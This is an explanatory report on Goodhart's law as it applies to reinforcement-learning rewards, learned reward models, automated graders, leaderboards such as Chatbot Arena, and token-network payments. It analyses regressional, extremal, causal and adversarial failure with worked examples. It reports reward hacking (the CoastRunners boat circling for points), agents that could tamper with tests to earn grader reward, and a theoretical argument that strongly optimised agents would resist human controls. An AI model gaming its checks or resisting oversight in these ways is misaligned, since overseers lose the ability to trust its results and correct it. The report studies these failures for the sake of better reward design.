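# Goodhart's law in AI training rewards and token rewards: how measures fail when optimised, and how to design for it

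## What Goodhart's law says, and how AI training and token networks depend on proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for once people use it as a target. It began in 1975 as a remark about monetary policy, and writers on education, management and computing have since applied it to their own fields. It is especially relevant to reinforcement learning and token networks. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, engineers choose a number and a training procedure alters the program to raise it. In a token network, software pays strangers in a digital currency according to a number that the software can compute. In both cases the number is a proxy for what the people who chose it want, and the training or payment creates pressure to raise it.

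### The law and its wordings

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to bring down inflation, which they could not set directly, so they looked for something they could control more directly that moved with it. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, describes what followed in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018). Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a count of the money in the economy, such as cash plus certain bank deposits) that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst in whichever aggregate a country had chosen as its target.

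At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, and he says he based it on only limited empirical observation. His entry gives two mechanisms. People under a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target have an incentive to show that they hit it, so they may overlook manipulation that they notice. The second mechanism gets less attention, but it applies to anyone who both designs a reward and reports the results.

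The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar statement about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Campbell said that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where contractors were paid according to schoolchildren's gains on a test and taught the answers to some of its items. This corrupted the scores, which stopped showing what the children knew, and distorted the teaching, because lesson time went into memorising answers.

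The popular wording came two decades later. In a 1996 chapter on accountability, Keith Hoskin gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997, online 2009), a paper about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart described a tendency in statistical regularities and Campbell described a matter of degree, but Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions and is false if taken literally. None of these statements is a theorem, and for decades nobody tried to turn them into one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, are among those who have since tried, and their results go both ways. In one of their models, the goal and the measurement error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies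 more than the error. Pushing the measure harder then keeps improving the goal without limit, even though the correlation between the two fades to nothing. In another model, very large errors are much more common and tend to occur with low values of the goal, so the same push drives the goal towards its minimum. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, reviewed cases from economics to ecology and concluded that the failure is often only partial. The law is therefore a reason to examine a particular measure, but it doesn't show how badly that measure will fail.

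### Goal, proxy, optimiser, gap

All the versions share a structure. There is a goal, which is what the designer wants and usually cannot measure. There is a proxy, the measurable quantity that the designer rewards in its place. There is an optimiser, meaning whoever or whatever pushes the proxy up. And there is a gap between proxy and goal, which Majka and El-Mhamdi write as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $M$ is the proxy, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. An optimiser can raise $M$ by raising $G$ or by raising $\xi$, and the reward is the same either way. Which of the two happens depends on which is easier. John and colleagues make this a precondition of the whole phenomenon: there has to be more than one way of producing the proxy.

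The equation also helps explain why a measure's good track record is weak evidence that it will work as a target. While nobody is optimising $M$, the discrepancy may stay small or vary for unrelated reasons, so $M$ can track $G$ closely. The central banks chose the aggregates with the best records, but those records came from years when the aggregates were not targets.

A second measurement can sometimes show roughly how large the gap is between a proxy and what it is meant to measure. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a target in the English health service for emergency departments to see patients within four hours. Official figures showed that hospitals met the target for 90 per cent of patients, but in a survey only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen in that time. Patients may misremember their waits, so manipulation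 may not explain all of the 21-point difference. But some hospitals had made patients queue in ambulances outside, and others had put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" only for cases where optimisation itself causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. They sort these cases into four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and point out that all four matter more as optimisation pressure grows. Optimisation pressure is how hard search, training or payment pushes the proxy.

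### Reward in reinforcement learning

An agent, in this field, is a program that acts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the standard model as a loop. The agent sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is just a number, and the cycle repeats. The rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what has gone before is its policy. Training lets the agent act many times over and adjusts the policy after each round, so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The ideal end point is the policy with the highest expected total reward:

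$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The designer's goal does not appear in this formula, so it has an effect only to the extent that the rewards reflect it.

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on video games, including the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

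The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It did not finish the race, and it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored more than was possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent more than human players.

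Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a boat hits twenty targets on its way to the finish, where its run ends. A boat that circles the lagoon instead hits three targets per circuit and can continue until time runs out. After seven circuits, the circling boat leads 21 to 20, and every further circuit widens the lead.

The boat's circling was a failure of the reward rather than of training, as DeepMind (2020) described it. The points for hitting targets were a shaping reward, which an agent collects on the way to the real objective because it reaches that objective too rarely to learn from it alone. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners they made circling the best policy. A better training algorithm would have produced a boat that circled more efficiently. One safe form, called potential-based shaping, roughly speaking adds reward for gains in position and subtracts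 it for losses, so a boat that returns to where it started has earned nothing overall.

The same problem has appeared outside that one badly laid-out game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented a set of small test environments, some of which had a reward visible to the agent and a separate performance function that scored what the designers wanted. Two leading learning algorithms of the time learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the performance function. According to the paper, this was unsurprising because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with the difference between the two. Gaining proxy reward in ways that fail the goal is called reward hacking.

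### Learned rewards, graders and KL divergence

Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as one remedy. They thought a very small amount might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. Human feedback is now an ordinary part of training language models, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model usually gives each answer a score, $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is about 73 per cent. Engineers then use these scores to train the language model, called the policy, on far more answers than people could read.

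This creates two gaps, the first between what is good and what a rater prefers in a quick comparison, and the second between what the rater would prefer and what the reward model predicts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes two sources of error that roughly match these gaps, misspecification and estimation error, and argues that the risk from both stays contained as long as optimisation is limited. OpenAI anticipated the second gap in 2016, when it warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal.

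Where a task has a checkable result, developers can instead use a grader, which is a program or model that checks the agent's work and issues the reward. A grader for programming tasks might run the agent's code against a set of tests. The goal is working software, but the proxy is passing tests, so an agent could earn the reward with code that fails in ways the tests don't cover, or by tampering with the tests. Changing the source of reward changes the gap between proxy and goal but doesn't close it, and Thomas and Uminsky argue that this problem is built into the method. Developers train a neural network by improving a measure, so in machine learning the measure is the target from the outset.

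KL divergence measures how far a trained policy's behaviour has moved from its starting policy, but not whether the change was an improvement. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability before, with each response weighted by how often the trained policy gives it. If training has changed nothing, the divergence is zero. Suppose the starting policy gave two answers equally often and the trained policy gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. If the favoured answer had risen to 100 per cent, it would be about 0.69. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that moving away from the starting policy is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty.

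### Payment in token networks

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single owner. A token is a unit on such a ledger, which its holder can usually sell. The networks in this report pay for contributions through token emission, in which the software creates new tokens on a fixed schedule and distributes them under fixed rules. Miners (some networks call them providers or workers) receive tokens for supplying work or a service, such as data storage. Validators receive tokens for checking or scoring what the miners supply. Either may have to put up a stake, which is a quantity of tokens locked up to gain influence or as a deposit.

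Earlier peer-to-peer systems, in which users shared their own machines' resources, relied on goodwill and social recognition rather than payment. *Ethics of Blockchain Technologies* (2025) argues that such incentives do not scale, because only people who value those rewards will contribute, whereas money attracts nearly everyone.

Token networks pay by formula partly because anyone can join under any number of names, with no employer to vet them and no manager to monitor their work. One person can pose as many by opening multiple accounts, called Sybil accounts. The computers that keep the ledger must also calculate the same amount for every payment, so they all need to use the same rule. And people deciding whether to buy equipment want to know beforehand what it will earn. These are all reasons to publish a formula, but anyone who can read it can look for the cheapest way to satisfy it.

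A simple token reward scheme divides a fixed emission among miners in proportion to their measured work. Suppose a network issues 1,000 tokens a day and ten miners each report 100 units of work, so each receives 100 tokens. If one miner finds a way to report 200 units without doing more work, that miner's income rises to about 182 tokens and each other miner's falls to about 91. This loss gives the honest miners a reason to copy the trick.

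Defenders of token rewards can answer that tokens align the interests of different groups. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) notes that they can do this because a token's value is tied to the value added to the network. *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* (2025) models a related idea. In each round, a rule picks a winner among the participants and pays out tokens. The payments change how concentrated the holdings are, and that concentration affects the token's value, so someone who damages the network also reduces the value of their own rewards.

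The argument is sound, but it is weak for a small holder. If a miner who owns 0.1 per cent of the tokens gains 1,000 dollars from faked work, and that work costs all holders together 10,000 dollars, the miner bears only 10 dollars of the loss. A miner who sells at once bears even less, and Yang et al. (2025), in *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, report that users of Farcaster, a social network with several token schemes, immediately exchange their token rewards for more established cryptocurrencies. The study is also relevant to whether networks should publish their reward formulas. One Farcaster token, MOXIE, paid users by a weighted sum of posting, replying and staking, which Yang et al. consider more prone to gaming. Farcaster's own reward programme uses an undisclosed algorithm, which a co-founder has said is meant to prevent farming and gaming. An operator can keep its algorithm secret if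 participants are willing to trust it, but this is mostly impossible in a network designed so that nobody has to trust an operator.

### Searching for behaviour and attracting people

AI training and token rewards both have a goal, a proxy, an optimiser and a gap between the proxy and the goal. They differ mainly in where the pressure on the proxy comes from. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, and John and colleagues take the AI research to have shown that optimising a proxy is enough to make it fail, even if nobody intends that result. A token reward instead attracts people who look for behaviour that scores well, and some of them join only because they have spotted a flaw.

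A rat bounty in Hanoi in 1902 worked much like a token network without computers. French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for each dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the rat population seemed unaffected. As corpses accumulated, the officials switched to paying for tails and opened the scheme to the general public at one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands. People then noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were found to be breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than before.

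This difference affects what designers can do. An AI developer owns the optimiser, and can stop the training, examine the policy, correct the reward and start again from an earlier copy. A network cannot switch off its participants or recover tokens they have already sold. But people have something to lose, so a deposit can deter them before they act, while a policy in training has nothing at risk except the reward. The difference may narrow if AI agents come to behave more like the rat breeders than the boat. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong optimisation of general-purpose AI agents would favour those that resist human controls, because controls get in the way of high scores, though this argument is theoretical.

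Anyone who sets or judges a reward has to answer several questions in order, because each answer informs the next. The first is in which of the four ways the proxy is likely to fail, and the second is how much of the goal will remain under heavy optimisation. Those answers help the designer decide what to measure and how steeply the reward should rise with it. In AI training, the designer must then decide when to stop optimising against a learned reward, how to build an automatic grader, and how to find out how often agents game it. In a token network, the designer has to ask what payments for trades, accounts and posts actually buy, and whether payments for wireless coverage or data storage buy something more substantial. The designer must also decide how to pay the validators who score that work, and their scores are another proxy. The last questions are how often to audit and how large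 a deposit a cheat must stand to lose before cheating becomes unprofitable.

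## Telling apart the four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a designer who keeps whatever scores above some cut-off on a proxy. The designer could be an engineer choosing among trained models or a network choosing which miners to pay. Choosing high scorers is enough to produce regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure occurs when the designer also intervenes to raise the proxy, and adversarial failure occurs when somebody with different aims exploits it. The type of failure matters because the remedies differ. Extra measurements correct for luck in the scores, but they don't stop a miner who can recognise a test from exploiting the proxy.

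Imagine a token network that rents out its miners' computers. Validators send each miner test requests and time the replies, and the network pays the fastest miners most. The goal is good service for customers. The proxy is measured speed, and it could fail in all four ways.

### Regressional failure: high scorers are partly lucky

Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the gap between the proxy $M$ and the goal $G$ is normally distributed noise. An item with a very high $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it probably also has positive noise. They call this the most fundamental variant of Goodhart's law, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

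The size of the disappointment is easy to derive. Write $M = G + \xi$, where goal and noise are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero and have variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$. For jointly normal quantities, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line, and its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of $G$ and $M$ is just $\sigma_G^2$, since the noise is unrelated to the goal. So

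$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\, m$$

The correlation between $G$ and $M$ is $\rho = \sigma_G/\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}$, and its square is the fraction in front of $m$. Hence

$$\text{expected goal gain} = \rho^2 \times \text{proxy gain}$$

This form applies only when the noise is unrelated to the goal and the proxy is in the same units as the goal. For any other jointly normal pair, when the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the goal rises by $\rho$ standard deviations on average.

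Suppose the goal and the noise each have variance 1. The proxy then has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and $\rho^2$ is one half. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of 100 therefore scores about $2.51 \times 1.41 = 3.5$ on average. Its expected goal value is half that, about 1.8, and noise accounts for the other half.

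A buyer who expected 3.5 will be disappointed, but the selection did no harm. A candidate picked at random has an expected value of zero, and the chosen one falls below that only about once in a hundred times. Searching more candidates still helps. The best of 10,000 has a proxy score of about 5.4 and a goal value of about 2.7. These results depend on the bell curves, as Majka and El-Mhamdi showed with their contrasting models.

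Suppose 100 miners in the computer-rental network differ in true speed about as much as a week's test results vary by chance. The network pays a bonus to the miner with the week's fastest test result. On average, that miner loses half of its lead over the group's mean the following week, without having changed anything.

That drop on a second measurement is the sign of regressional failure. The remedy is to keep the winner but discount its score. Demski and Garrabrant note that Bayesian estimation deals with this variant because it combines the measured score with prior knowledge about the candidates. If all the scores are equally noisy, this means multiplying every lead by $\rho^2$, which does not change the ranking. If some miners have had only a few tests, Bayesian estimation pulls their scores further towards the average, which can change who wins. More measurement also helps. Averaging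 four independent readings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, raises $\rho^2$ to 0.8 and lifts the expected goal value of the best of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare the answers of two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of comparisons between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a laboratory privately enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best. The study drew on about 2 million votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

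To find private entries, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each codenamed model who had made it. They attributed 10 variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories.

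They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be due to chance. If the margins of error are at the usual 95 per cent level, two copies of the same model should differ by about 12 points on average. But a laboratory that can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one, so luck will raise its published scores on average.

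An appendix to the study gives the figures needed to apply the squared-correlation rule. After 3,000 votes, chance alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If 27 variants were all equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations, or 13 points, too high. That error would make an evenly matched model appear to win about 52 per cent of the time.

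Variants usually do differ. In the appendix's illustration, the true spread is 20 points, so $\rho^2$ is $400/(400+40)$, or about 0.91. The best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average variant, and 38 of those points would be real. Larger true differences increase what the laboratory gains by testing many variants and reduce the share that comes from luck.

The operators, now called Arena, put the boost from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, the study's formula gives 17.7, but it is an approximation that runs high. Using the exact average for the largest of 50 draws gives about 14. The two sides are fairly close on luck but much further apart on the total effect. Singh and colleagues' summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 for 20. Arena replied that the size of the simulated effect depended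 on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with sampling noise, and that helping to find the best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge that published scores are badly inflated, but not to the complaint about fairness, because a laboratory with one entry cannot pick the best of 27. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way. Arena says a policy it published in March 2024 lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address the incentive: a laboratory that can hide its low scores has a reason to enter more variants, and the public loses information about how well its models usually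 do.

Arena also argued that luck fades as new votes arrive. It does, but how fast depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000 would reduce a 13-point error only to about 8 points. Calculating the score from fresh votes alone would remove the bias at once. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies still test codenamed variants, and only a released model's score joins the leaderboard.

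The same kind of selection now happens in automated research systems, where AI agents propose experiments, run them and build on whatever scores best. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator as part of the system, because the system's reported gains depend on how closely the evaluator's score matches true quality. A second evaluation that plays no part in the search would show how much of a winning experiment's score was luck.

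### Extremal failure: the relationship changes at high scores

A proxy can track the goal well over the range a designer has seen but stop doing so at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. In *model insufficiency*, the designer has used a simplified relationship that is accurate only near the original data. In a *change in regime*, a different process takes over beyond some point. They compare a change in regime to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so measured speed no longer has its usual link to damage.

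Suppose that quality follows $G = x - x^2/100$, where $x$ is some feature of an answer, and that all past answers had $x$ between 0 and 10. The line $G = 0.9x$ fits those answers to within a quarter of a point, so a designer could easily miss the curve and reward $x$ itself. True quality peaks at 25 when $x$ is 50, then falls to zero at $x = 100$, where the line predicts 90. Raising $x$ further makes quality negative, which could never happen in the regressional example.

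Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 US states used AI essay graders that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. A wide vocabulary may be a reasonable sign of quality when students write in earnest, but a random text generator can produce one without making any argument.

The rental network could fail like this without anyone cheating. Among ordinary miners, faster replies mostly mean better machines, but differences among the very fastest may mostly reflect how close each miner is to the validator's computer. Paying the top few would then select for closeness to the validator, which doesn't help customers elsewhere.

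Extremal failure persists when the test is repeated, because the nearby miner is fast every week. It shows up when someone measures the goal directly at several levels of the proxy and finds that the two diverge at high levels. Demski and Garrabrant treat it as a problem of extrapolation and note that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional failure. A pilot scheme under mild optimisation pressure may therefore not reveal it.

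The remedy is to stay within the range where the relationship between proxy and goal holds, or to gather new evidence before going further. Thomas and Uminsky describe one way to stay within that range, the quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016. Roughly, it chooses at random among good options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This gives up some value, and it works only if the designer knows what range of ordinary actions is safe.

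### Causal failure: moving the proxy doesn't move the goal

A proxy may be correlated with a goal without causing it. A designer can use such a proxy to choose among existing items but not to improve them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimising for that reward produces longer answers that are no better.

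Suppose length is informativeness plus noise, and quality is informativeness plus separate noise, where informativeness and the two noise terms each have variance 1. If an engineer picks an existing answer that is one unit longer than average, its expected quality is half a unit above average, because its length is evidence of informativeness. If the engineer instead pads every answer by one unit, quality does not change.

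Manheim and Garrabrant describe three types of causal failure, which differ in where the designer intervenes:

- **Shared cause.** The designer acts on something that drives both proxy and goal. Training a model to be as informative as possible would raise both length and quality. But the remaining differences in length would then be noise, so length would stop being useful for choosing among answers.
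- **Intermediary.** The designer acts on a link between the goal and the proxy. If a model that understands a problem tends to show its working, and graders reward working, then training it to show working in every answer raises the grades without improving its understanding.
- **Metric manipulation.** The designer sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes students' grades.

Causal failure can happen without any mistake about how things work. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses a correct model of wind speeds to place windmills. Once enough windmills stand in one area, they change the wind there, and the model no longer applies.

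In the rental network, customers might be happiest with miners whose machines rarely go offline, because careful operators prevent crashes and answer complaints. If the network released software that automatically restarts crashed machines, careless operators' machines would spend more time online too. Customers would benefit from the restarts, but much less than you would predict from the old correlation.

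In a causal failure, the proxy correlated with the goal in past data, but the correlation disappears when someone deliberately moves the proxy. A small randomised trial can test for this, for example by padding a random half of a set of answers and asking experts to rate them all. If the proxy fails the trial, the designer can still use it to choose among items that nobody has altered to raise it, or can reward something that does cause the goal.

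### Adversarial failure: someone else benefits from the gap

In adversarial failure, another party, whom Manheim and Garrabrant call the agent, has a goal different from the designer's. They describe two types in which the designer offers no incentive and two, known as cobra effects, in which the incentive creates the problem.

In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent selects or arranges things in advance, knowing that the designer will later choose by the proxy. *Campbell's law*, in the narrower sense used here, is one form of this. The designer's proxy is $M_R = G_R + X$, where $X$ is irrelevant to the designer's goal. The agent knows this and selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A$ is the agent's own goal. Suppose a consultant sends a grant committee only those project proposals that are both profitable for the consultant and impressive in ways the committee overvalues. When the committee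 picks the highest scorers, it unknowingly favours the consultant's profits.

In a *normal cobra effect*, the designer rewards the proxy, and the agent finds another cause of the proxy and changes that instead. The name comes from a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed the snakes. People in Hanoi did the same with rats. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the reward only makes the agent search or select harder, which worsens regressional or extremal failure. One example is a laboratory that enters many variants on a leaderboard because a high rank is valuable, although Manheim and Garrabrant wrote before the Arena dispute.

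Essay-grading software can fail in this way too. Thomas and Uminsky report that essays by students in mainland China did well on length and word choice and received higher scores from the software than from expert graders. This suggests, but does not prove, that some students had memorised passages to reuse. A trained model could also become the adversary by manipulating its reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its models as unlikely to be capable of this and warns that its findings might not hold for models that are.

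In the rental network, a miner might recognise the validator's test requests and send them to a fast machine while ordinary customers wait for a slow one. Repeating the tests would confirm the miner's high score, but customers' own timings would show slower service. The gap between the two would be largest among miners with the most to gain from it, and would probably grow after the network published its payment formula.

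The remedy has to change what the agent can do or stands to gain. The network could make test requests look like customers' requests, use several measures that are hard to game at the same time, or require a deposit that the agent would lose by cheating. Better statistics alone won't be enough, because the agent can respond to each improvement.

### Mixed cases and overlaps

Chatbot Arena fits more than one variant. Publishing the best of 27 scores produces regressional error, but laboratories do it because they gain from a high rank. Singh and colleagues also found that training a small model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge. They trained three copies of the model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent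 of comparisons against a fixed rival. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6 per cent correlation with the real leaderboard, but that past correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. Even so, the experiment shows a way to raise an Arena-style score that fresh votes would not correct, because visitors would keep preferring the trained model on the kinds of question they tend to ask.

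The label can also depend on what one counts as an agent. The boat in CoastRunners that circled a lagoon for points had reached a part of the game where a higher score no longer meant progress in the race, so the failure is extremal. But if the trained policy counts as an agent rewarded with points, the failure is a cobra effect, because the policy found another way to raise the score. Either way, the first repair is to change how the game awards points.

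Causal and regressional failure overlap for a different reason, and telling them apart takes an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant show that a designer who is wrong about causes can still avoid causal failure by using the measure only to select among existing cases. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model that seemed to predict strokes but relied on factors such as accidental injuries and colonoscopies. Its data recorded stroke diagnoses, which depended on seeing doctors as well as on having a stroke. Using the model to choose patients adds regressional or extremal error. Causal failure would begin only if someone tried to lower the predicted risk by cancelling colonoscopies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure and predicts that the two will look alike in its experiments.

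One could also argue that regressional failure doesn't belong under Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, yet in the bell-curve model each extra point on the proxy brings the same expected gain in the goal at every level. The correlation does weaken, however. In the example with equal variances, it is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent, so the proxy is much worse at ranking the top candidates. The category is still useful to someone setting a reward, if only because people often mistake ordinary luck for cheating.

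The adversarial category has a different weakness, which is that it describes who breaks the relationship between proxy and goal rather than how it breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an agent can break it in any of the other three ways. The four variants are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a proxy than as categories for sorting failures. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) uses them in a related way, to connect them with an existing classification of AI safety problems.

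### A short diagnosis

The designer needs some direct evidence about the goal, even if it is too slow or expensive to collect for every item. Expert ratings of 50 answers might be enough, or complaints from a random sample of customers. The designer can then ask four questions.

1. **Does the gap persist with fresh measurements?** Measure the top scorers again, using data that played no part in choosing them and, if possible, a different measuring device. If their scores fall back into line with the goal, the gap was regressional.
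2. **Does it appear only at extremes?** Compare proxy and goal among middling scorers as well as top ones. If they agree in the middle and separate at the top, the failure is extremal.
3. **Does moving the proxy by hand move the goal?** Raise the proxy for a random half of the items. If the goal stays put, the proxy is causally useless as a target, however good its past correlation.
4. **Does anyone gain from the gap?** List everyone who is paid or ranked by the proxy and work out the cheapest way for each of them to raise it. If that way is cheaper than doing the real work, expect adversarial failure.

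If more than one answer points to a problem, the proxy needs more than one repair. The fourth question requires no data, so the designer can ask it before launch. Its answer also limits how far the designer can trust the other three, whose results may not hold once payments begin. In the rental network, a miner whose measured speed stays high week after week has passed the repeat test, but it could be a good miner, one close to the validator, or a cheat. Timing requests sent from ordinary customers' addresses would show whether the miner is also fast for customers.

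## Estimating how badly a proxy can fail

A designer who knows what kind of failure to expect still has to estimate how severe it will be. Some proxies keep yielding more of the goal however hard they are optimised. Others stop helping at some point, and a few eventually yield less of the goal than a random choice would. Several groups have proved which proxies behave in which way, under assumptions that real rewards only partly meet.

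### The tail of the error

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal $G$, so knowing how good an item is doesn't help predict the proxy's error on it. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of items by proxy score and look at the correlation between proxy and goal among those items as $\alpha$ shrinks. The correlation falls to zero in the *weak* form of the law, making further selection useless, and turns negative in the *strong* form, making further selection harmful.

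Which form applies depends mostly on the tail of the error, or how quickly very large errors become rare. If errors follow a bell curve, those above six standard deviations are about 290 times rarer than those above five. If the chance of exceeding a given size falls as the cube of that size, errors above six units are only 1.7 times rarer than errors above five. A tail is usually called heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve.

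Suppose the goal and error are both normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. By the squared-correlation rule, an item with a proxy score of $t$ has an expected goal value of $t/2$. For example, an item with a score of 4 could have a goal value of 2 and an error of 2, or a goal value of 0 and an error of 4. The density of a goal value $g$ and an error $\xi$ is proportional to $e^{-(g^2+\xi^2)/2}$, so the even split is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely. A high score is therefore much more likely to come from a moderate goal value and a moderate error than from one huge error.

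Now keep the same goal but give the error a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls roughly as $1/x^4$ for large $x$. An item that scores 100 is probably an ordinary item with an error of about 100. If its goal value were one unit higher, it would need an error of only 99, but errors of 99 are just 4 per cent more common than errors of 100. The score is therefore almost no evidence about the goal. For large $t$,

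$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=t] \approx \frac{4}{t}$$

The expected goal is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100, compared with 5 and 50 if the error were normal. As $t$ grows, it approaches its average of zero.

An exponential tail lies on the border between these cases. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a three-way split for goals with an upper limit and independent errors. For example, suppose an answer is worth 1 if correct and 0 if not, and half of all answers are correct. To score $t$, a correct answer needs an error of $t-1$ and an incorrect one needs an error of $t$. The chance that an answer scoring $t$ is correct therefore depends on how much more common an error of $t-1$ is than an error of $t$.

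| Error | Chance correct at score 3 | At score 10 | At score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 92% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, density falling as $1/x^4$ | 84% | 60% | 51% |

With a power-law error, the correlation between score and goal value among the top items can turn negative. Suppose the cut-off score is 10 and the error's density falls as $x^{-3.5}$. An item with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and such items score 16.7 on average when they pass. An item with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9, and such items average 16 when they pass. The worse items that pass therefore have the higher average score.

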